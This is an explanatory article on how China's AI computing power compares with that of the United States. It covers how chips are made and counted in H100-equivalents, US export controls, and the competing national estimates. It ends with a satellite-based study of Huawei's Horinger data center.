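# China's shortfall in AI computing power relative to the United States

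## What AI computing power is and how it is counted

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs. It comes from specialized chips, which AI companies install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands. The United States has the most compute, and China is a distant second. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek use both American chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, and Chinese chips, mostly from Huawei. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them. Huawei and its suppliers make fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia and its suppliers.

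The size of China's shortfall depends heavily on what is counted. Published estimates of the gap range from several-fold to more than twentyfold. Analysts who agree on the facts about the chips can still reach very different ratios if one counts all the chips in place and another counts only those made this year, or if one counts the computing power Chinese companies own and another counts what they can use.

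### The parts of an AI chip

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model for users. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time, so an AI chip (also called an accelerator) has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel.

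People use the word "chip" to mean either a bare piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in its study of Huawei's prospects. In the finished device, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic. Manufacturers cannot make a die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. The logic dies sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build from dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Logic and memory are mounted on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and thousands of tiny connections running through it. The whole assembly is called the package. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two full-size logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

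The memory has to be close to the logic die because it holds the model's weights, and the die can only work as fast as they arrive. This rate of delivery is the memory bandwidth. Large models also spread over many chips, which must exchange intermediate results, and slow links between the chips leave expensive arithmetic units idle. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares Nvidia's own link, which moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, with a common industry standard that moves 64.

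### From blueprint to data center

A chip begins with a designer such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei. Most designers own no factory. They design each chip for one process node, which is one generation of one manufacturer's technology, using specifications from that manufacturer. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A designer that loses access to its manufacturer has to change much of the design before another manufacturer can make the chip.

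The manufacturer, or foundry, starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimeters across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, washes away part of the coating and etches the exposed material underneath. It repeats this process with different masks to build up the chip in layers, which takes hundreds of steps. Printing the patterns with light is called photolithography. For the finest patterns, foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips this way, while China's largest foundry, SMIC, has to work without EUV machines.

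Some dies always come out defective. The share that work is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* has no defects with probability *e*^(−*DA*). In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimeters would work at the same defect density. A foundry with middling yields can therefore do well making phone chips but badly making AI chips.

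Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's HBM and ship it to TSMC, which cuts up the wafer, tests the dies and joins the good ones to the memory. This last step, called advanced packaging, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. By late 2025 the shortage had moved, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. AI companies can therefore get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but getting more memory and packaging requires new factories.

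The finished packages go into servers, the servers into racks, and the racks into a data center that must supply each chip with around 1,000 watts, plus roughly as much again for cooling and other overheads. The chips also need software to divide the work among them. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, and Huawei's use CANN. A shortfall at any of these points holds up everything else, so a country with plenty of electricity and skilled designers may still have few working chips because it lacks memory.

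### The H100-equivalent

To add up unlike chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in late 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses it as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is one division and one multiplication:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

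"8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits reduces precision but increases speed, and as a rough rule, halving the digits doubles the speed. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits (the format FP8) and 989 trillion at 16 bits (FP16). Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference.

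Huawei's Ascend 950DT, its strongest chip of 2026, does 1,000 trillion operations a second at FP8. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion, so one 950DT counts as about half an H100 (0.505).

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, has no native FP8 mode, so it has to be compared with the H100 in FP16. Its published FP16 rates run from about 750 to 800 trillion operations a second, or 0.76 to 0.81 of the H100's 989 trillion. Epoch AI counted Huawei's 2025 production of roughly 600,000 of these chips as 460,000 H100e, or about 0.77 each. The 910C scores higher than the 950 even though it is older. Huawei shrank the logic dies from two of about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, and the 950's gains come partly from low-precision formats that the 910C lacks.

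Converting Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, into H100 equivalents takes an extra step because analysts usually cite its total processing performance. This measure, used in American export rules, multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20's figure is 2,368. Dividing by 8 bits gives 296 trillion operations a second, which is 0.15 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. By this measure, it takes nearly seven H20s to equal one H100.

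### What the H20 reveals about the unit

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but sold for over 40% of its price. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 typically sold for about $12,000 in 2024, against $28,000 for an H100 or its close relative the H200. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s that year. The H20's price was high for its speed partly because Chinese companies could not legally buy an H100. Much of the rest of the difference is due to memory, since Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to get under the American limits but left its memory at least as fast as the H100's.

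When a chip generates text for one user, the speed of its memory can matter more than its peak rate of operations. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read all 70 gigabytes and perform about two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations. An H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes 21 milliseconds, while the operations take 0.07 milliseconds at the peak rate. On an H20 the operations take 0.47 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long, but the user doesn't notice because reading the weights still takes far longer.

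Operators get more out of a chip by serving many users with each pass through the weights. If an H20's memory were no faster than an H100's, it would still keep pace with an H100 until about 45 users shared a pass. Arithmetic speed would limit an H100 only at about 300 users. Long conversations make memory speed matter even more, because the chip must also reread stored results for each one. But a model processes thousands of tokens in one pass when it takes in a long prompt, and training also uses large batches. Arithmetic speed is the limit in both cases, so the H20 is worth about a seventh of an H100. An H100e total uses only this lower value, though the H20 is worth much more when memory speed is the limit.

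The choice of measure also affects national and company totals. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much arithmetic capacity as Huawei, counting only the chips that Huawei could build in 2026 with Chinese-made HBM. The ratio is 71 for memory bandwidth.

A better measure of computing power does not always favor China. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The test load imitates the work of an AI agent, in which each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 that the system has already processed (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). On this load, Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, a far larger lead than its 8-bit rate would suggest. World capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold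 in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026). The new index therefore favors whoever has the newest Nvidia systems. One weakness of the index is that, in a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput that the formula predicted.

Most counts still use peak arithmetic speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, acknowledges that such figures leave out memory and software but uses them because it has no better measure. That seems fair, as long as readers don't treat a ratio in H100e as a ratio of useful work.

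### Why published ratios differ

A chip's arithmetic rate is a ceiling. Utilization is the share of that ceiling that a real workload achieves, though engineers also use the word for the share of a fleet's chips that are in use. In tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, an H100 reached 700 to 750 trillion operations a second on large FP16-class multiplications, 70 to 75% of its peak. DeepSeek reportedly measured the 910C at about 60% of H100 performance, so they take 60% of the H100's peak and estimate that the Huawei chip reaches 593 trillion, about 80% of its own peak. If DeepSeek compared achieved speeds, which is the more natural way to run a test, the result would be 420 to 450 trillion, and the 910C's utilization would be lower than the H100's. Software can make an even larger difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that, on identical Nvidia racks, changing only the program that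 serves the model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip.

Computing power can be counted as a stock, the amount in place at a given date, or as a flow, the amount a country or company makes or acquires over a period. The two are easily confused. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio for flow can be very different. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China by sale or smuggling, and less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell its B30A chip there.

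Sales grow so fast that recent chips make up most of the world's stock of AI computing power. Each year's new chips have had about 2.5 times the total computing power of the previous year's. At that pace, the latest year's chips account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years' chips for 84%. A country that held 10% of the world's stock but obtained only 3% of a year's new computing power would fall to about 6% by the end of that year, even if it lost no chips. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips on delivery, which is some time before they begin operating.

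Some ratios compare companies rather than countries. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. That ratio leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side, and imports and Huawei's domestic competitors on the Chinese side, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, though journalists can easily report it that way.

Estimates of a country's computing power also depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, but noted that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available over the internet. Chinese companies rent chips in data centers abroad, and neither a count by location nor a count by owner includes these in China's total. Epoch AI's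 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding rented and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk includes both and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. The wider count is better for estimating what Chinese developers can build this year. Owned chips matter more when assessing the risk that a foreign government might cut off access.

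A tenfold gap in national compute, roughly what the RAND researcher Lennart Heim assumed in 2025, need not mean a tenfold gap in the largest training run. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a Chinese developer with a much smaller total can come close by concentrating it on one training run. It then has less left for experiments and for users. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compared compute to factories: a firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or supply the whole market.

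The number format can also change the estimated American advantage. Nvidia's newest chips process 4-bit numbers very fast, while the older H200 has no special circuits for them. IFP estimated that if Nvidia could sell H200s to China freely, the American advantage would be between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt the 4-bit format.

### Export controls to December 2024

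The American and Dutch governments justify their controls on national security grounds, though the particular aim has varied.

- 2018 to 2019, EUV machines. Heim dates the American effort to keep them from China to 2018. ASML needs a Dutch license to export them, and in 2019 the Dutch government let a license for a Chinese sale lapse. The official basis is that EUV machines are dual-use goods, civilian products with military applications.
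- October 2022, AI chips and chipmaking tools. The US Commerce Department required licenses for sales to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both arithmetic and link speed, and of equipment for advanced chipmaking. It said it wanted to stop China from using advanced computing for modern weapons, military decision-making and abusive surveillance. Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, with slower links, to fit the rule.
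- September 2023, deep ultraviolet machines. The Netherlands began to require licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print with light of a longer wavelength than EUV does. The government cited their possible military uses.
- October 2023, a tighter American rule. The Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed and set limits on total processing performance and on performance per unit of die area. The declared purpose was to close off ways around the 2022 rule, and the new limits covered the A800 and H800. They did not cap memory bandwidth, and the H20 followed in February 2024.
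- December 2024, high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the memory controls took effect at the turn of the year. The Commerce Department said the aim was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and for AI with military uses.

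## Estimates of China's total AI computing power

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese developers use. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD report their sales in China, but smuggled chips go unreported. The four largest American cloud companies would not tell the newsletter ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two independent estimates. Aqib Zakaria added up chips, while Nick Corvino estimated how many chips it would take to do the work that Chinese AI systems do. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

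### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's count has four parts:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

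Legal purchases are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies. Zakaria converted Epoch AI's sales estimates for each model to H100e. The H20 contributes the most, with about 224,000 H100e from 1.5 million chips, and the H800 adds 116,000. Nvidia designed both for the Chinese market, so their sales are fairly easy to assign to China. China's share of A100 sales is uncertain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, including to China until the controls of October 2022. The conversion for AMD's MI308X looks wrong, because Zakaria describes the chip as equivalent to the H20 but counts it as 0.66 of an H100, while an H20 counts as 0.15. The difference comes to only about 17,000 H100e.

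For smuggled chips, Zakaria began with a median estimate of 140,000 for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He counted each chip as one H100, since smugglers have every reason to carry the best chips they can get. For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the total 200,000 times, each time with random values for the uncertain inputs. The median was 312,000 H100e. This was 30% higher than his earlier figure of 240,000, which he revised after news broke that executives of the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

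Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are weak and add only about 70,000 H100e. Eight smaller suppliers make up the rest. Company reports support many of these numbers, though some stop at mid-2025. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, much of Huawei's production still used logic dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan before the controls tightened, so these chips are not all strictly Chinese-made. The conversion to H100e assumes that the chips reach their designers' published speeds.

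Rented compute is the largest and least certain part of the total. Zakaria listed data centers outside China that Chinese companies built or are known to use, and gave each a range of possible sizes. The biggest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He estimated other sites in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States from tender documents and press reports, then accounted for undiscovered deals with a multiplier that can only be a guess.

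The total is 14% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, that would be too wide for a 90% range, because all four would rarely be far too high or far too low at once. The combined range would then be something like 2.2 to 4 million. But the errors are partly linked. For example, Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for both legal imports and Huawei's chips, so a mistake in Epoch AI's method could affect both. He also made no deduction for chips that have burned out.

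### Working back from demand

Corvino's count starts with inference, which ChinaTalk put at 237,000 H100e running around the clock for all Chinese AI systems. The largest single item, about 50,000 H100e, is business use through programming interfaces. Corvino had no good Chinese data for this, so he used an OpenAI report on its business customers. About 200 of them had each used more than a trillion tokens in a year, and about 9,000 had each used more than 10 billion, for a total of at least 290 trillion. At 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour, serving them takes about 41,000 H100e. He then added rough allowances for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

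Some of the other items are even less certain. Corvino allowed 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems, which choose the videos and products that apps show, and 45,000 for surveillance, military uses and industry, the figure he is least confident in. He estimated that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e in total. At the rate he used for business customers, they would need nearly 16,000. Either casual questions go to models that need much less computing power, or the 1,000 H100e estimate is too low.

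To estimate the compute used for training, Corvino began with DeepSeek's V3 model, which took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, according to the company. He multiplied this by 1.5 because he suspects that Chinese companies understate their compute. He then estimated how many such runs, experiments and failed runs five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-linked groups carry out in a year, and added video models, image models and driving simulations. The total was 298 million H100e-hours, or about 71 times the adjusted figure for V3. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization. That gives each chip 2,336 useful hours a year, so the work requires about 128,000 H100e.

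Two more assumptions turn this workload into a national total. Corvino assumed that 55% of the chips installed for inference are busy at any moment, since operators keep spare capacity for peak hours. He then assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use, because many chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55) + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e, the minimum base

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e, the whole fleet

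Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives answers from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, so neither adjusted his estimate to match the other's. But a range this wide does little to confirm a count of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both counts could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

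The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines fleet utilization as the share of all chips ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. By his figures, 237,000 H100e are active in inference and an average of 34,000 in training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000 in all. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half his answer. He instead divided 558,000, which already allows for quiet hours in inference and for the eight months a year when training clusters stand idle. Getting from 271,000 to 2.8 million would require fleet utilization of just under 10%, slightly below the bottom of his range. Corvino's estimate therefore adds little support to Zakaria's 2.8 million.

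### What Chinese companies own

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's estimate is 14%. The two are close for the chips that both include, and ChinaTalk's is higher because it counts more kinds of chips. Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought openly. ChinaTalk, which took its figures for these chips from Epoch AI, puts them at about 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of a world total of 20 million. Chips from smaller Chinese designers add one percentage point, smuggled chips just over two, and rented chips about five, which accounts for the rest of ChinaTalk's 14%.

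Smuggled chips probably also explain why Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that about 10% of world compute ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the 1.16 million that Chinese companies bought openly gives 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total.

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated among American companies than among Chinese ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, more than four times what all Chinese companies combined own. Of the five, all but Meta rent out part of their compute, some of it to Chinese customers.

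*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave the older estimate of China's share, 15%, based on a sample covering only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Ratios from such small samples are unstable. This one puts the United States ahead by five to one, while another set of Epoch AI cluster figures, from March 2025 and reproduced on the website *US vs China*, has 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China, or nearly eight to one. Epoch AI's ownership data show China's share falling over time, so some of the drop from 15% to 5% may be real. It is impossible to tell how much, because the 5% figure is based on sales rather than known clusters.

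Counting chips without adjusting for their speed makes the gap in computing power look smaller than it is. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. The Chinese figure is plausible, since ChinaTalk's lists of legal imports and Chinese designs contain about 4.4 million chips. But the average chip on those lists has only 31% of an H100's arithmetic speed. CSIS also notes that the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chips.

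### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing", its term for computing capacity suited to AI. According to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), the United States has no equivalent figure because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways. Chinese officials measure computing capacity in petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) and exaflops (thousands of petaflops). An H100 performs 0.989 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so one exaflop equals about 1,011 H100 equivalents (H100e).

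| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100e, if the figure is for 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 0.09 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.43 million |

The figures for 2024 and June 2025 come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as reported by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) and by Gu (2025) in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. Another government body, the National Data Administration, gave a nearly identical figure of 780 exaflops in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The total for the end of 2025 comes from the administration's annual report on digital development, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*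 (2026) summarizes. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports a total of 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, which Song (2026) gives as 1.882 million in *China's intelligent computing capacity reached 1.882 Million PFlops*. The newest total comes from a speech by Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, as reported by Internet Info Agency (2026).

CGTN specifies 16-bit arithmetic for the March 2026 figure. The same format very likely applies to the end-of-2025 figure, since Hu said computing power grew 50.9% from then to June 2026, which matches the rise from 1,590 to 2,400 exaflops. If the 1,590 exaflops were an 8-bit figure, it would equal only 0.8 million H100e.

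At 16-bit precision, the official total for the end of 2025 is 1.61 million H100e, 12% below the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The two figures are close, given how different the methods are. They are less close if Chinese data centers don't report smuggled chips to the authorities, because ChinaTalk's count without those chips is 1.37 million, and the official total is 18% higher than that. The official total may also include older or weaker chips that ChinaTalk leaves out.

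The government seems to know reasonably well how much computing power is installed. CGTN reported that a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops of capacity, nearly three quarters of the March total. That total does not measure how heavily the chips are used.

The growth of the official figures is harder to believe. The total rose almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, which would mean about 700,000 H100e of new capacity. Officials probably changed the number format or the kinds of equipment they count. The total then doubled in the second half, adding 810,000 H100e. Huawei's production of its leading chip in all of 2025 came to only about 460,000, and Nvidia's H20 sales had stopped in April. Some of the increase may come from chips that companies had bought earlier and then switched on, or from data centers that had not reported before. The official series is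 therefore better evidence of roughly how much computing power China had at the end of 2025 than of how fast it was adding more.

The "dark compute" in The Star's headline comes from comparing the ministry's April 2026 figure with China's capacity on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times as large. But the Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, and it ranks them by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI mostly does not. The Star cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. Most of the "dark" compute is in ordinary AI data centers that were never candidates for the ranking.

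### The higher estimates of late 2026

In October 2026, IFP estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and would have 8.8 million in 2027. The count covers Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the 2027 total.

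IFP's figure is 1.8 million H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, but most of the difference could be growth, since the world's stock of AI compute roughly doubled between the two estimates. Rented compute accounts for almost none of the difference, because IFP puts it at about 1 million H100e, as ChinaTalk did in April. Smuggled chips make up a fifth of IFP's total, or about 900,000 H100e, according to the breakdown in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That leaves about 2.7 million H100e for legal imports and Chinese designs, twice ChinaTalk's figure for the same categories. Huawei's 2026 production explains a good part of the increase. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. ChinaTalk's April list does not include this kind of chip.

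The forecast for 2027 already looks too high. It assumes that rented compute will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, and this growth makes up over 40% of the expected increase. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for chips going to foreign data centers with large Chinese customers. If rented compute stayed at 1 million and everything else grew as IFP expected, the total would reach 7 million.

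IFP's report is also the source of a claim that the United States has 16 times as much AI compute as China, which 80,000 Hours repeats in roughly those words. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the ratio as comparing the compute available to top American AI developers with that available to Chinese developers, including what they rent abroad, rather than the countries' totals. ServerNews calls it an advantage in training compute. IFP uses the ratio to estimate how far Chinese models should trail American ones.

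The factor of sixteen cannot be the ratio of total US to Chinese computing power, because the United States would then own 74 million H100e (16 times 4.6 million). The whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025 and, if sales in 2026 grew at the usual 2.5-fold rate, around 40 million by October.

The gap between laboratories can be wider than the gap between countries because much of a country's compute never reaches its leading developers. China's compute also runs recommendation systems, surveillance and business software, and many of the chips sit in clusters too small for a large training run. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models. These shares imply that only about 60% of the total is suitable for such training.

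The November article estimates rented compute at about 1.2 million H100e. If that is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million, or 30% more than IFP estimated a month earlier. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative, and "a fifth" is a round figure, so a total of 5.5 million is almost as plausible.

### Comparing the estimates

The published figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The shares of 5%, 9% and 14%, the three-to-one ratio from CSIS and the 16-to-one ratio from IFP do not contradict one another.

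Policy could still depend on which definition is used. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, using a measure that includes memory and network speed. By arithmetic speed alone, the compute Chinese companies openly own was already below that limit, at about 8% of America's, but including smuggled and rented chips raised the figure to nearly 19%.

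The estimates disagree mainly about quantities that companies hide. For smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's median through 2025 is 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's is 660,000, and each lies well within the other's range. Rented compute is a bigger problem because ChinaTalk's own figures are inconsistent. Its estimate rose only from 1.03 million H100e in April to 1.2 million in November, but it also found that data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants had added about 700,000 between January and October. The April figure was therefore probably too high, perhaps by half a million, which would lower that month's total to about 2.3 million. The totals of 4.6 million and about 6 million for late 2026 also conflict, since they are only a month apart and growth in that time can't explain the difference.

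The estimates in the table are compared using assumed US totals of 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 (about three quarters of the world total) and 30 million by autumn 2026. The ratios for known supercomputers, unconverted chips and leading laboratories come directly from the sources.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | What it leaves out | United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Early 2025 | 15% of known AI supercomputer performance, by location | 80 to 90% of world capacity | 5 to 1 |
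| CSIS | End of 2025 (projected) | 4.6 million chips | Differences in chip speed | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of world compute, by owner | Smuggled and rented chips, smaller Chinese designers | At least 13 to 1 |
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops in China, about 1.6 million H100e | Rented chips, perhaps smuggled ones | 9 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, chip count | April 2026 | 2.8 million H100e, including smuggled and rented chips | Graphics cards, the smallest Chinese designers | 5 to 1 |
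| ChinaTalk, demand count | April 2026 | 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e, inferred from workloads | Any use the author missed | 3 to 1 up to 8 to 1 |
| IFP, national total | October 2026 | 4.6 million H100e, including smuggled and rented chips | No major source | 6 or 7 to 1 |
| IFP, laboratories | October 2026 | Compute available to leading AI developers | All other users | 16 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, newer model | November 2026 | About 6 million H100e, inferred from the rented share | No major source | 5 to 1 |

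## Huawei's Horinger data center and the use of many weaker chips

A single data center's computing power is easier to check than a national total, because satellites can photograph the cooling equipment on its roof. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of one of China's largest data centers, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The study estimated its computing power at 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

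### Measuring a data center from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its servers can draw. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units at Horinger and calculated how much heat they could remove. From this they estimated the IT power, which covers chips, servers and networking but not cooling. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has too few cooling towers for AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. The other two contain four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts.

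Three of the four buildings appear to be running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open in December 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks the site, puts the IT power now in use at only 170 megawatts. The unopened building and empty racks account for the difference. Reported rack occupancy in the Horinger New Area, the surrounding development zone, is about 76%, and Epoch AI applies that rate to every building.

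Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the models Huawei was selling four months before installation. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The 90% range for total computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The power estimate of 286 megawatts looks fairly solid. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI checked it against the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), which are both within about 20% of the estimate. The chip estimate can be roughly checked against local officials' figure of 146,000 petaflops of AI computing for the whole Horinger New Area, reported in ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 148,000 H100e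 for all the companies there, so the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei alone is probably too high.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the American site has 1.112 million H100e of computing power and runs on 946 megawatts. If that figure is right, Horinger could have anywhere from 3% to 13% as much computing power. In the central estimate, Colossus 2 has 14 times as much as Horinger, because it uses 5.6 times as much electricity and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. The same ratio can be explained by its chips, which are about four times as numerous and about three and a half times as fast.

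Horinger is probably not China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, whose Huawei chips total 123,000 H100e. That is 11% of Colossus 2's computing power. The largest AI data center in the world had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is about two years behind the record. Another building should bring Horinger to 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1.8 million a year earlier.

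### Linking weaker chips into larger systems

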